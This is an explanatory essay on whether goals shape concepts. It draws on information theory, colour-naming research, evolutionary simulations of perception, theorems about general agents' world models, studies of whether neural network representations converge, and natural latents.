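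Information theory treats a vocabulary as a way of compressing what people want to communicate. A word discards detail, and the question is which detail a community can afford to lose. Rate–distortion theory answers this with two quantities. The rate, I(X;W), is the average number of bits that a word W conveys about a thing X. The distortion, d, is the cost of a listener's taking one thing for another. The best vocabulary minimises

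I(X;W) + β × (average distortion)

where β says how many bits it is worth spending to reduce the distortion by one unit.

The firewood game shows the trade-off.

| Number of words | Nights they cover | Bits conveyed | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–7 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 1–3, 4–7 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 3 | 1–2, 3–5, 6–7 | 1.56 | 0.43 |
| 7 | one each | 2.81 | 0 |

If β is 0.5, two words are best, and if it is 1.5, three are. (A speaker who sometimes chooses between words at random can do slightly better than these clean divisions. The best possible trade-offs form the rate–distortion curve.)

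A goal can determine the distortion, because different mistakes matter to someone who wants to save the pipes than to someone who wants a warm room. It can also affect how often people need to refer to each thing, which researchers call communicative need. Finally, it can change β, because people who have more to lose from a misunderstanding should accept a larger vocabulary. The first two effects can move a boundary even if the number of words stays the same.

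The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and two colleagues proposed in 1999, replaces the distortion with a choice of relevant variable, Y. The best vocabulary keeps information about Y and discards the rest. If M is what the speaker means, it minimises

I(M;W) − β I(W;Y)

Suppose Y is whether the pipes will freeze. Identifying the night takes 2.81 bits, but only 0.86 of those bits are about the pipes. A vocabulary with one word for nights 1 to 5 and another for nights 6 and 7 would keep all 0.86. The firewood words convey 0.99 bits about the night but only 0.29 about the pipes. A vocabulary that is efficient for one purpose can therefore be wasteful for another, and here the goal affects efficiency mainly through the choice of Y.

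In *The evolution of efficient compression in signaling games*, Imel (2023) connected the two approaches by simulating games with ten states and ten signals, in which players either learned from reward or evolved over generations. Their vocabularies usually ended up near the rate–distortion curve. Their position on the curve depended largely on how steeply the payoff fell for near misses, so players who gained more from precision made finer distinctions.

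### How close colour words come to the limit

Most of the evidence about real vocabularies comes from colour words. In the World Color Survey, speakers of 110 languages in non-industrialised societies named 330 coloured chips. Researchers can place the chips in a standard colour space, where the distance between two nearby colours roughly matches how different they look.

*Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) compared these languages and American English with artificial vocabularies that were optimal for some value of β. On average, the real languages fell short of the optimum by 0.18 on the model's measure. Under an earlier theory, which measured complexity by the number of colour terms, the average shortfall was 0.70. The real vocabularies also resembled the artificial ones, with an average difference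 of 0.18 on a scale where 0 means identical, compared with 0.47 under the earlier theory.

The model requires an estimate of how often speakers mean each colour, which the researchers derived from the naming data. That could have made the fit too easy, so they tested the model on languages they had left out of the estimate. They also assumed that all languages have the same needs, and fitted only β separately for each. *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (2018), by the same researchers, concludes that small changes in β account for much of the variation between languages.

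This is impressive evidence that colour vocabularies are efficient, but not much evidence about the role of particular goals. The relevant variable is perceived colour, and nothing in the model represents ripe fruit or dye. Goals could enter the model only through the estimated needs and β.

The result also does not explain how languages become efficient. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) used neural networks to test possible processes in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*. Networks that learned words from earlier networks and also used them to communicate developed efficient, human-like colour vocabularies. Neither learning nor communication alone produced this outcome as clearly.

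The method is harder to apply where nothing corresponds to a colour space. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) applies the information bottleneck to kinship terms and points out that it is unclear how to estimate the limits on how people represent relatives. People may confuse two similar greens, but visual resemblance is unlikely to make them confuse an aunt with a grandmother.

### Warm and cool colours

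Gibson, Futrell and colleagues argued in *Color naming across languages reflects color use* (2017) that usefulness drives colour naming. They measured how uncertain an ideal listener would remain, after hearing a colour name, about which of 80 colour chips the speaker meant. In every language of the World Color Survey, names for warm colours such as red and yellow left less uncertainty than names for blues and greens.

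To explain this, Gibson and colleagues analysed 20,000 photographs in which people had marked the main object. Objects tended to be warm-coloured and backgrounds cool-coloured, and colours common in objects had more precise names. People mostly talk about objects, so they may need warm colour words more than cool ones. The researchers acknowledge that the causation could run the other way, since fruits may have evolved warm colours because primates notice them.

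Among the Tsimane', who farm, hunt and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, the average uncertainty was 4.88 bits, compared with 3.80 for English speakers in the United States. That is roughly the difference between guessing among 29 equally likely chips and guessing among 14. When naming pairs of objects that differed in colour, the Tsimane' used colour words less often than English speakers did, but they used them more often for artificial objects such as cups than for fruit and vegetables. This fits the idea that manufactured goods make colour words more useful, since two cups may differ only in colour. But a speaker can also distinguish a yellow banana from a green one by calling it ripe, so the Tsimane' may have used fewer colour words for natural objects because they had better alternatives.

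Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need*, tested whether perception alone could explain why languages name warm colours more precisely than cool ones. For each language, they made an artificial vocabulary with the same number of terms by grouping the 80 colour chips only by how similar they look. These vocabularies also named warm colours more precisely. Across chips, the precision of the artificial vocabularies correlated at .73 with the precision of the real languages when the researchers weighted each chip by how often its colour appears in objects. When they weighted all chips equally, the correlation was significant only after they left out the lightest and darkest rows, which gave .57.

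The colours of objects may partly reflect perception. Colours further from grey, and so more noticeable, were more common in objects (a correlation of .49). *Do we feel colours?*, a 2025 review, reports that people can distinguish warm colours at smaller physical differences than cool ones. The warm–cool difference is therefore weak evidence for need.

Zaslavsky and colleagues found better evidence with a different method. For any vocabulary, there is a pattern of colour use that lets it convey as much information as possible. Under that pattern, people can most precisely name the colours they need most, and a specific mathematical relation links need to precision. The object colours from the photographs came close to this relation with the real vocabularies (a correlation of .83), while a pattern derived from the purely perceptual vocabularies did not (.32). Nobody had used the naming data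 to choose the object colours, so the result suggests that needs shaped colour words beyond what perception predicts.

### Estimating each language's needs

If need matters, different needs might help explain why languages divide colours differently. In *What we talk about when we talk about colors*, Twomey, Roberts and colleagues (2021) estimated how often speakers of 130 languages need to mention each colour, using the chips that speakers chose as the best example of each colour term. They assumed that a term's best example is the average of the colours it covers, weighted by how often speakers need to mention each one. For example, if the best "red" lies to one side of the reds, they inferred that speakers need to mention the colours on that side more often. When more than one pattern of need would fit a language's best examples, their method picks the most even one.

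Averaged across languages, speakers needed to refer to some bright yellows and reds up to 36 times as much as some browns and blue-green pastels. The researchers then predicted which term speakers would use for each color chip and compared the predictions with a separate naming experiment from the survey. For 84 percent of the 110 languages tested, the estimated needs gave significantly better predictions than assuming that speakers needed all colors equally. Part of the improvement came from needs that all languages share, and part from needs that differ between languages.

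Nobody counted how often speakers mention each colour, so "need" here includes anything else that shifts the best examples. One candidate is vividness, since some chips are more vivid than others. But vividness correlated only weakly with average need (.13), and it cannot explain differences between languages because everyone saw the same chips.

Some independent evidence also suggests that the estimates reflect real needs. The colours of ripe fruit eaten by primates had higher estimated need than those of unripe fruit. Communities' needs were 8.4 percent more similar when they shared an ecological region, but sharing a language family made no significant difference. These effects are small, and most of the variation between languages remains unexplained.

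None of these studies fully separates the effects of perception and need on colour naming. The .73 correlation means the perceptual vocabularies account for about 53 percent of the variation in precision across chips, but need could explain some of the same variation. Twomey and colleagues found that replacing equal needs with estimated ones typically moved a term's predicted best example by two chips on the chart of 330. Perception therefore seems to set the general layout of colour categories, with need adjusting positions within it.

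This somewhat supports the boundary claim, because boundaries vary with needs while human colour vision stays much the same. But the needs belong to whole communities and were not randomly assigned, so simulated agents allow a more direct test. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, the researchers varied how finely agents had to distinguish a target colour from the alternatives. Imel reports that this helped determine how complex the agents' vocabularies became, much as payoffs did in his own simulations.

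Even perception may partly reflect need. Zaslavsky and colleagues suggest that human colour vision may have adapted to how often colours occur in natural scenes, and languages to how often people have to communicate them. If so, some of what these studies attribute to perception may result from an evolved goal.

A word can also stay in use after the need that shaped it has passed. *Search Efficiency Drives Reference Production Across Modalities, But Colour Is Special*, published in February 2026, discusses why speakers mention colour when it does little to help a listener find an object. One suggestion is that they do so out of habit, because colour words have worked so often before.

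### Language models' categories

Language models learn words from human text without needing to find ripe fruit or choose between cups. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested models that process both images and text. The models' colour names matched people's well for typical examples of colours but differed considerably for others. The models used 21 common terms, compared with the 11 basic categories found in human studies, and some added words for lightness to make finer distinctions. They also gave the same colour different names depending on the object it appeared on.

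The agreement suggests that a learner can acquire categories shaped by other people's needs without having those needs. Children presumably do this when they learn colour words from adults. The claim that a learner's goals shape its categories therefore applies less directly to shared words, since the goals of earlier speakers may explain those categories.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compared how language models and people group everyday things, treating both as forms of compression. The models' broad categories matched people's, but the models captured finer distinctions, such as typicality, less well. By the study's measure, the models compressed more efficiently than people did. This need not mean that human categories are wasteful, since people use them for many purposes that a single measure of distortion leaves out. The firewood words would likewise look inefficient to someone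 who measured only what they convey about the pipes.

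## Whether many goals lead back to the same concepts

An agent's goals change from hour to hour, so its concepts have to serve many different goals. This may be the most serious challenge to the idea that concepts depend on goals. If an agent needs concepts that work for almost any goal, those concepts may not depend on any particular goal, and agents with quite different goals may end up with the same concepts.

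### More goals for the agent in the cabin

If an agent in the cabin wants only warmth, it can merge the eight states into two groups. If it then acquires other goals and must use one set of groups for all of them, two states can share a group only when they are interchangeable for every goal. A new goal can therefore split a group but never join two.

| Goal added | Groups needed so far |
|---|---|
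| The fire is lit | 2 |
| The lamp is on | 4 |
| Exactly one of the two is on | 4 |
| The door is red | 8 |

The third goal requires no new distinctions, because an agent that distinguishes all four combinations of fire and lamp can already tell whether exactly one is lit. Different goals can also require the same distinctions. An agent that sometimes wanted a fire and sometimes wanted exactly one of the two lit would need the same four groups, even if it never wanted light for its own sake.

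This weakens the learning claim for agents with many goals, since they might learn the same categories whatever those goals are. It doesn't affect the selection claim, because an agent's current goal still determines which distinctions it uses.

The concepts that remain still depend on the range of goals, though. A hundred more goals about fires and lamps would not make the agent keep track of the door's colour.

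The argument also concerns distinctions more than groupings. With all four goals, the agent puts each of the eight states in its own group, so it no longer treats any two alike. A concept such as "fire lit" joins four of those states and lets the agent apply what it learned in one to the others. Having many goals can explain why the agent must tell the eight states apart, but not why it would join those particular four.

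### Perception tuned to payoffs

The same question applies to what animals evolved to perceive. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that natural selection favours perception that tracks payoffs rather than truth. In the evolutionary simulations in *The interface theory of perception* (Hoffman, Singh and Prakash, 2015), ways of perceiving that tracked the true structure of the simulated world routinely lost to those that tracked payoffs, unless payoffs rose or fell steadily with the true quantity. Hoffman compares perception to a computer's desktop, where icons are useful because they hide what happens inside the machine.

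*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the theory with a frog whose eggs survive best in moderately salty pools. Suppose there are 11 pools, numbered from freshest to saltiest, and laying eggs in them is worth 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0. The frog can see only two colours. One kind of frog sees the five middle pools as green and the rest as red, so its colours follow the payoff. Another kind sees pools 1 to 5 as red and 6 to 11 as green, so its colours follow the order of saltiness.

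Berke and colleagues give the frog a second goal, eating fly larvae that do best in fresh water. In the table, the larvae are worth 10 in the freshest pool and one less in each saltier pool, down to 0.

| Pools that look green | Eggs: red pools | Eggs: green pools | Larvae: red pools | Larvae: green pools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–8 | 4 | 17.6 | 5 | 5 |
| 6–11 | 9.2 | 11 | 8 | 2.5 |

Each number is the average value of a pool of that colour. The first frog does much better when laying eggs, because a green pool is worth 17.6 to it on average and only 11 to the second frog. But it can learn nothing about larvae from its colours. Which frog leaves more offspring depends on how much each task matters.

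To study the effect of many tasks, Berke and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents and 11 resources, each of which an agent saw in one of two colours. Every agent made 100 choices per generation. It always knew which payoffs applied and chose the colour with the higher average payoff, but it could not change how it saw the resources. Agents with higher total payoffs had more offspring, which occasionally saw one resource in a different colour than their parent did. After 1,500 generations, the researchers checked whether the most common way of seeing was "veridical", meaning that all the resources of one colour came before all those of the other.

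With one set of payoffs, veridical perception won in only 8 percent of the simulations, much as Hoffman would expect. It won in 12 percent with five sets, in more than half with 200, and in 97 percent with 2,000. Fewer sets were enough if they differed more. With just two sets that overlapped by about half, veridical perception won 91 percent of the time, and when the overlap was only about 10 percent, it always won.

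This convincingly answers the simulations with a single goal, but "veridical" is a weak standard here. In the condition with 2,000 tasks, 82 percent of the final agents divided the pools near the middle, into a group of five and a group of six. These agents could not tell pool 1 from pool 5. An even division probably did best because the payoffs were equally likely to peak anywhere on the scale. If most tasks had concerned fresh water, the best boundary would presumably have moved towards the fresh end. The variety of goals explains why the order was preserved, but the boundary may still reflect which goals were common.

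The idea is older. Hoffman and Singh (2012) credit the vision scientist David Marr with the view that flexible behaviour created pressure for "a true description of what is there". According to Berke and colleagues, Hoffman and Singh saw no principled reason why more goals would make perception truer, but left the question open until someone had modelled it.

The reply also works only if perception stays the same when goals change. Berke and colleagues present this only as a condition, and accept that goals can direct attention to some properties. The brain scans of people searching films for vehicles suggest that such attention reaches deep into visual processing, so the condition may hold only in part. An animal that perceives more dimensions than it has tasks could also reserve one dimension for each task. Berke and colleagues accept that Hoffman may be right about animals with few goals,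 such as dung beetles.

### Agents that can reach many goals

In the frog simulations, perceiving the world's order was merely advantageous. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
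- The agent always sees the complete state, and chance plays no part in its choices.
- A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that a certain action leads from one state to another. The agent's choices then determine an estimate of P whose error is at most

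√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that lighting the fire in the cabin succeeds 80 percent of the time. The agent is given a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can switch the lamp first, and then at most k of its next ten attempts to light the fire must succeed, or it can repaint the door first, and then more than k must succeed. Its first action shows which outcome it treats as more likely. A perfect agent bets on "more than k" for every k up to 7 and on "at most k" from 8 upwards, so an observer can infer that the probability is about 0.8.

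Longer goals give more precise estimates. If the agent's chance of success is always at least 90 percent of the best possible, the error is at most 6 percentage points when n is 101, and 0.6 points when n is 10,001.

The theorem does not cover an agent that cares only about the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that even if such an agent always chooses perfectly, it may be impossible to learn anything about the transition probabilities from its choices. An imperfect agent also need not learn very rare transitions. The theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information, not that the agent uses a model to plan.

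Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's third assumption. The researchers still recovered the probabilities with a small average error, which shrank as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

The theorem takes the states as given and allows goals about any of them, so two such agents would have to contain nearly the same model whatever they currently wanted. If the goals could be only about the fire, the proof would work just as well in a cabin with two states, "lit" and "unlit", and the agent could ignore the lamp and the door. The theorem therefore supports the many-goals argument only in part. It shows that an agent with many goals must predict what happens to the things those goals are about, but not that every agent would divide the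 world into those things.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random and cannot see the whole state. The theorem still holds, with a looser bound, provided that δ is below one half. The paper also shows that much simpler goals are enough, each offering a choice between only two sequences.

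The result for hidden states sounds paradoxical because it applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the real states, so an agent can reach a goal without knowing it. If the goals referred only to the agent's observations, even a perfect agent would not need to know the underlying world. For example, an agent that wanted only a high reading on its thermometer might never need to distinguish a warm room from a match held under the bulb.

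Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether any real agent is so generally capable. They prove that for any imperfect agent that chooses actions based only on its current state and goal, and any failure rate below 1, there is some goal, perhaps a very long one, on which the agent fails more often than that. This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, who limit the length of the goals, but it makes their assumption less realistic for long goals.

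Lu and colleagues therefore consider one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that depend only on that transition, its choices determine an estimate with an error of at most

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)

With δ at 0.01 and n at 101, the error for lighting the fire is at most 0.7 percentage points, compared with 5.7 under the original theorem. But an agent that is good with fires and bad with lamps may have an accurate model of fires and a useless model of lamps. So what an agent must know still depends partly on which goals it does well on. Similarly, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment.

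### Neural networks with different training

Artificial neural networks allow a more direct test, because researchers can train them on different tasks and compare the results. A network's training objective is a goal only in a loose sense, but it determines what counts as an error, as a person's goal does in Kruschke's model of attention. If the objective shapes the categories, networks with different objectives should differ in which things they represent as similar.

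In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the opposite. Their "platonic representation hypothesis" is that as networks become more capable, they converge on one shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. To test this, they took 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision network represented most similarly, and the ten whose captions a language network represented most similarly. The two lists overlapped more when the language network was more capable.

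But larger networks can look more alike by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that some measures give higher scores to representations with more dimensions, even unrelated ones. Deeper networks also have more layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match, which makes a high score by chance more likely. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairs of pictures and captions many times and measuring how much agreement remained.

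They did this for 204 pairs of networks. The correlation between agreement and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when they measured agreement using all the distances between items, but stayed near 0.85 when they used the overlap between nearest neighbours. They concluded that networks increasingly agree on which things are close to each other, but not on how close.

Even that agreement may be coarse. In a set of only 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbours may just be other cars. In a larger set, a vision network might choose cars photographed from the same angle, while a language network chooses captions about the same model of car. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the set to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the average overlap between the networks' lists of ten nearest neighbours fell from 13.5 percent to 0.8 percent. Pairs of networks that had both learned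 from images, or both from text, did not show this drop. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language networks agree on broad categories but organise the members of each category differently.

Researchers still disagree about how to interpret these results. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) examines the difference between agreeing about relations and agreeing about distances. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), that paper finds that networks also agree on the tree of short links that connects all the items. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88 percent of the shared links join nearest neighbours, so this largely repeats the evidence from nearest neighbours.

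Shi and colleagues also think that the critics may have overstated their case. Looking for ten neighbours among millions is a finer test than looking for ten among a thousand, which explains at least part of the drop in overlap. Correcting for the choice of best-matching layers can also remove a real trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, agreement on distances still increased with the size of the language network. They conclude that it remains open whether networks converge on a single overall structure.

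The agreement on broad categories matters most for goal-dependence because it suggests that learners with different objectives can arrive at similar groupings, as the similarity account would predict. But people took the photographs and wrote the text, so the networks may agree partly because both learned from what people find worth recording. Predicting text also requires many distinctions, so the networks resemble agents with many goals more than agents with one. A network trained only to find warm objects would be a better test of how a narrow goal affects categories.

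Some theory supports the view that the objective has a small effect. In a simplified mathematical model, Shi and colleagues proved that two learners with different objectives would rank the distances between things in the same order, though the distances themselves would differ. However, several of their predictions failed in trained networks that did not meet the model's assumptions, so it is unclear how far the result applies.

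Two networks may agree because they face similar tasks, so even full agreement would not prove that the world has only one correct set of categories. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to that inference and suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may need to consider what representations are for.

### Concepts as tools and as natural latents

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, have a practical reason to ask whether different agents share concepts. If an AI system's concepts depended on its own rewards, people might not be able to explain to it what they want.

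In a blog post, Kaj Sotala takes a view close to the goal account, describing concepts as "cognitive tools that are used for getting rewards". Sotala adds that people seem to build models of their environment automatically, without needing a reward. Curiosity rewards them for finding concepts that summarise what they have seen, though different people are curious about different things. A commenter objected that much concept formation is just neurons strengthening their connections when they are active together. Something like a reward may operate inside the brain, but that doesn't make it a reward for the whole person.

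As with prediction, if curiosity and every local learning signal counted as rewards, Sotala's view would cover nearly all concepts but explain few of them. If only the person's own wants count, the view leaves out part of how concepts form, as Sotala concedes in his caveat.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when two agents' concepts must be translatable, whatever the agents want. A latent is a variable that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it observes. Suppose one stove heats two rooms, and an agent sees only the rooms' temperatures. "The stove is lit" is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

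1. Mediation: once the agent knows whether the stove is lit, one room's temperature says nothing more about the other's. Any remaining differences come from separate causes, such as a draught in one room.
2. Redundancy: either room's temperature is enough to tell whether the stove is lit.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two temperatures, and each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice can be certain of working out her latent from Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is also redundant.

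The "if" part holds because Bob's latent must account for everything the two rooms have in common. Either room alone is enough to tell whether the stove is lit, so his latent must contain that fact. The "only if" part holds because Bob could use the complete temperature of either room as his latent. Alice can be sure of a translation in both cases only if each room alone determines her latent.

The theorem also holds approximately, which matters because real cases are rarely exact. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does it again. The two batches nearly always give the same answer unless the coin is almost fair, so the theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the first answer to within about 0.12 bits of uncertainty. They also give the example of a gas's temperature,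 which one can estimate from any sufficiently large part of the gas.

Natural latents do not always exist. If the stove warmed the rooms so little that you often couldn't tell from a reading whether it was lit, redundancy would fail, and there might be no other variable that satisfied both conditions.

Even where translation is guaranteed, two agents may not share a concept. If Bob stores the first room's exact temperature, anyone could use it to work out whether the stove is lit, but Bob may never have grouped temperatures that way. Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to represent natural latents anyway, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection and so suits a system with limited capacity. This is plausible but isn't part of the proof. They also cite Huh and colleagues' findings as a sign that networks largely share internal representations, but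 the later tests support that less firmly.

Natural latents may help explain why someone would group a campfire with a candle. Either the light or the heat of a nearby object can show whether it is burning, so "burning" comes close to being redundant. It doesn't quite satisfy mediation, because a larger fire gives off more light and more heat, so the latent would also have to include the fire's size. "Things that warm me" has much less of this support, since a blanket and a dog warm people in different ways and have few other features in common. Sotala's view seems to fit such goal-derived categories better, while natural latents fit Boyd's clusters of properties with a common cause.

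The two positions conflict more directly over agents with different rewards. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the same two things. But if Bob never goes into the second room and none of his goals depend on it, he may have no reason to predict its temperature. In that case, the theorem does not show whether Alice could translate her concept into his.
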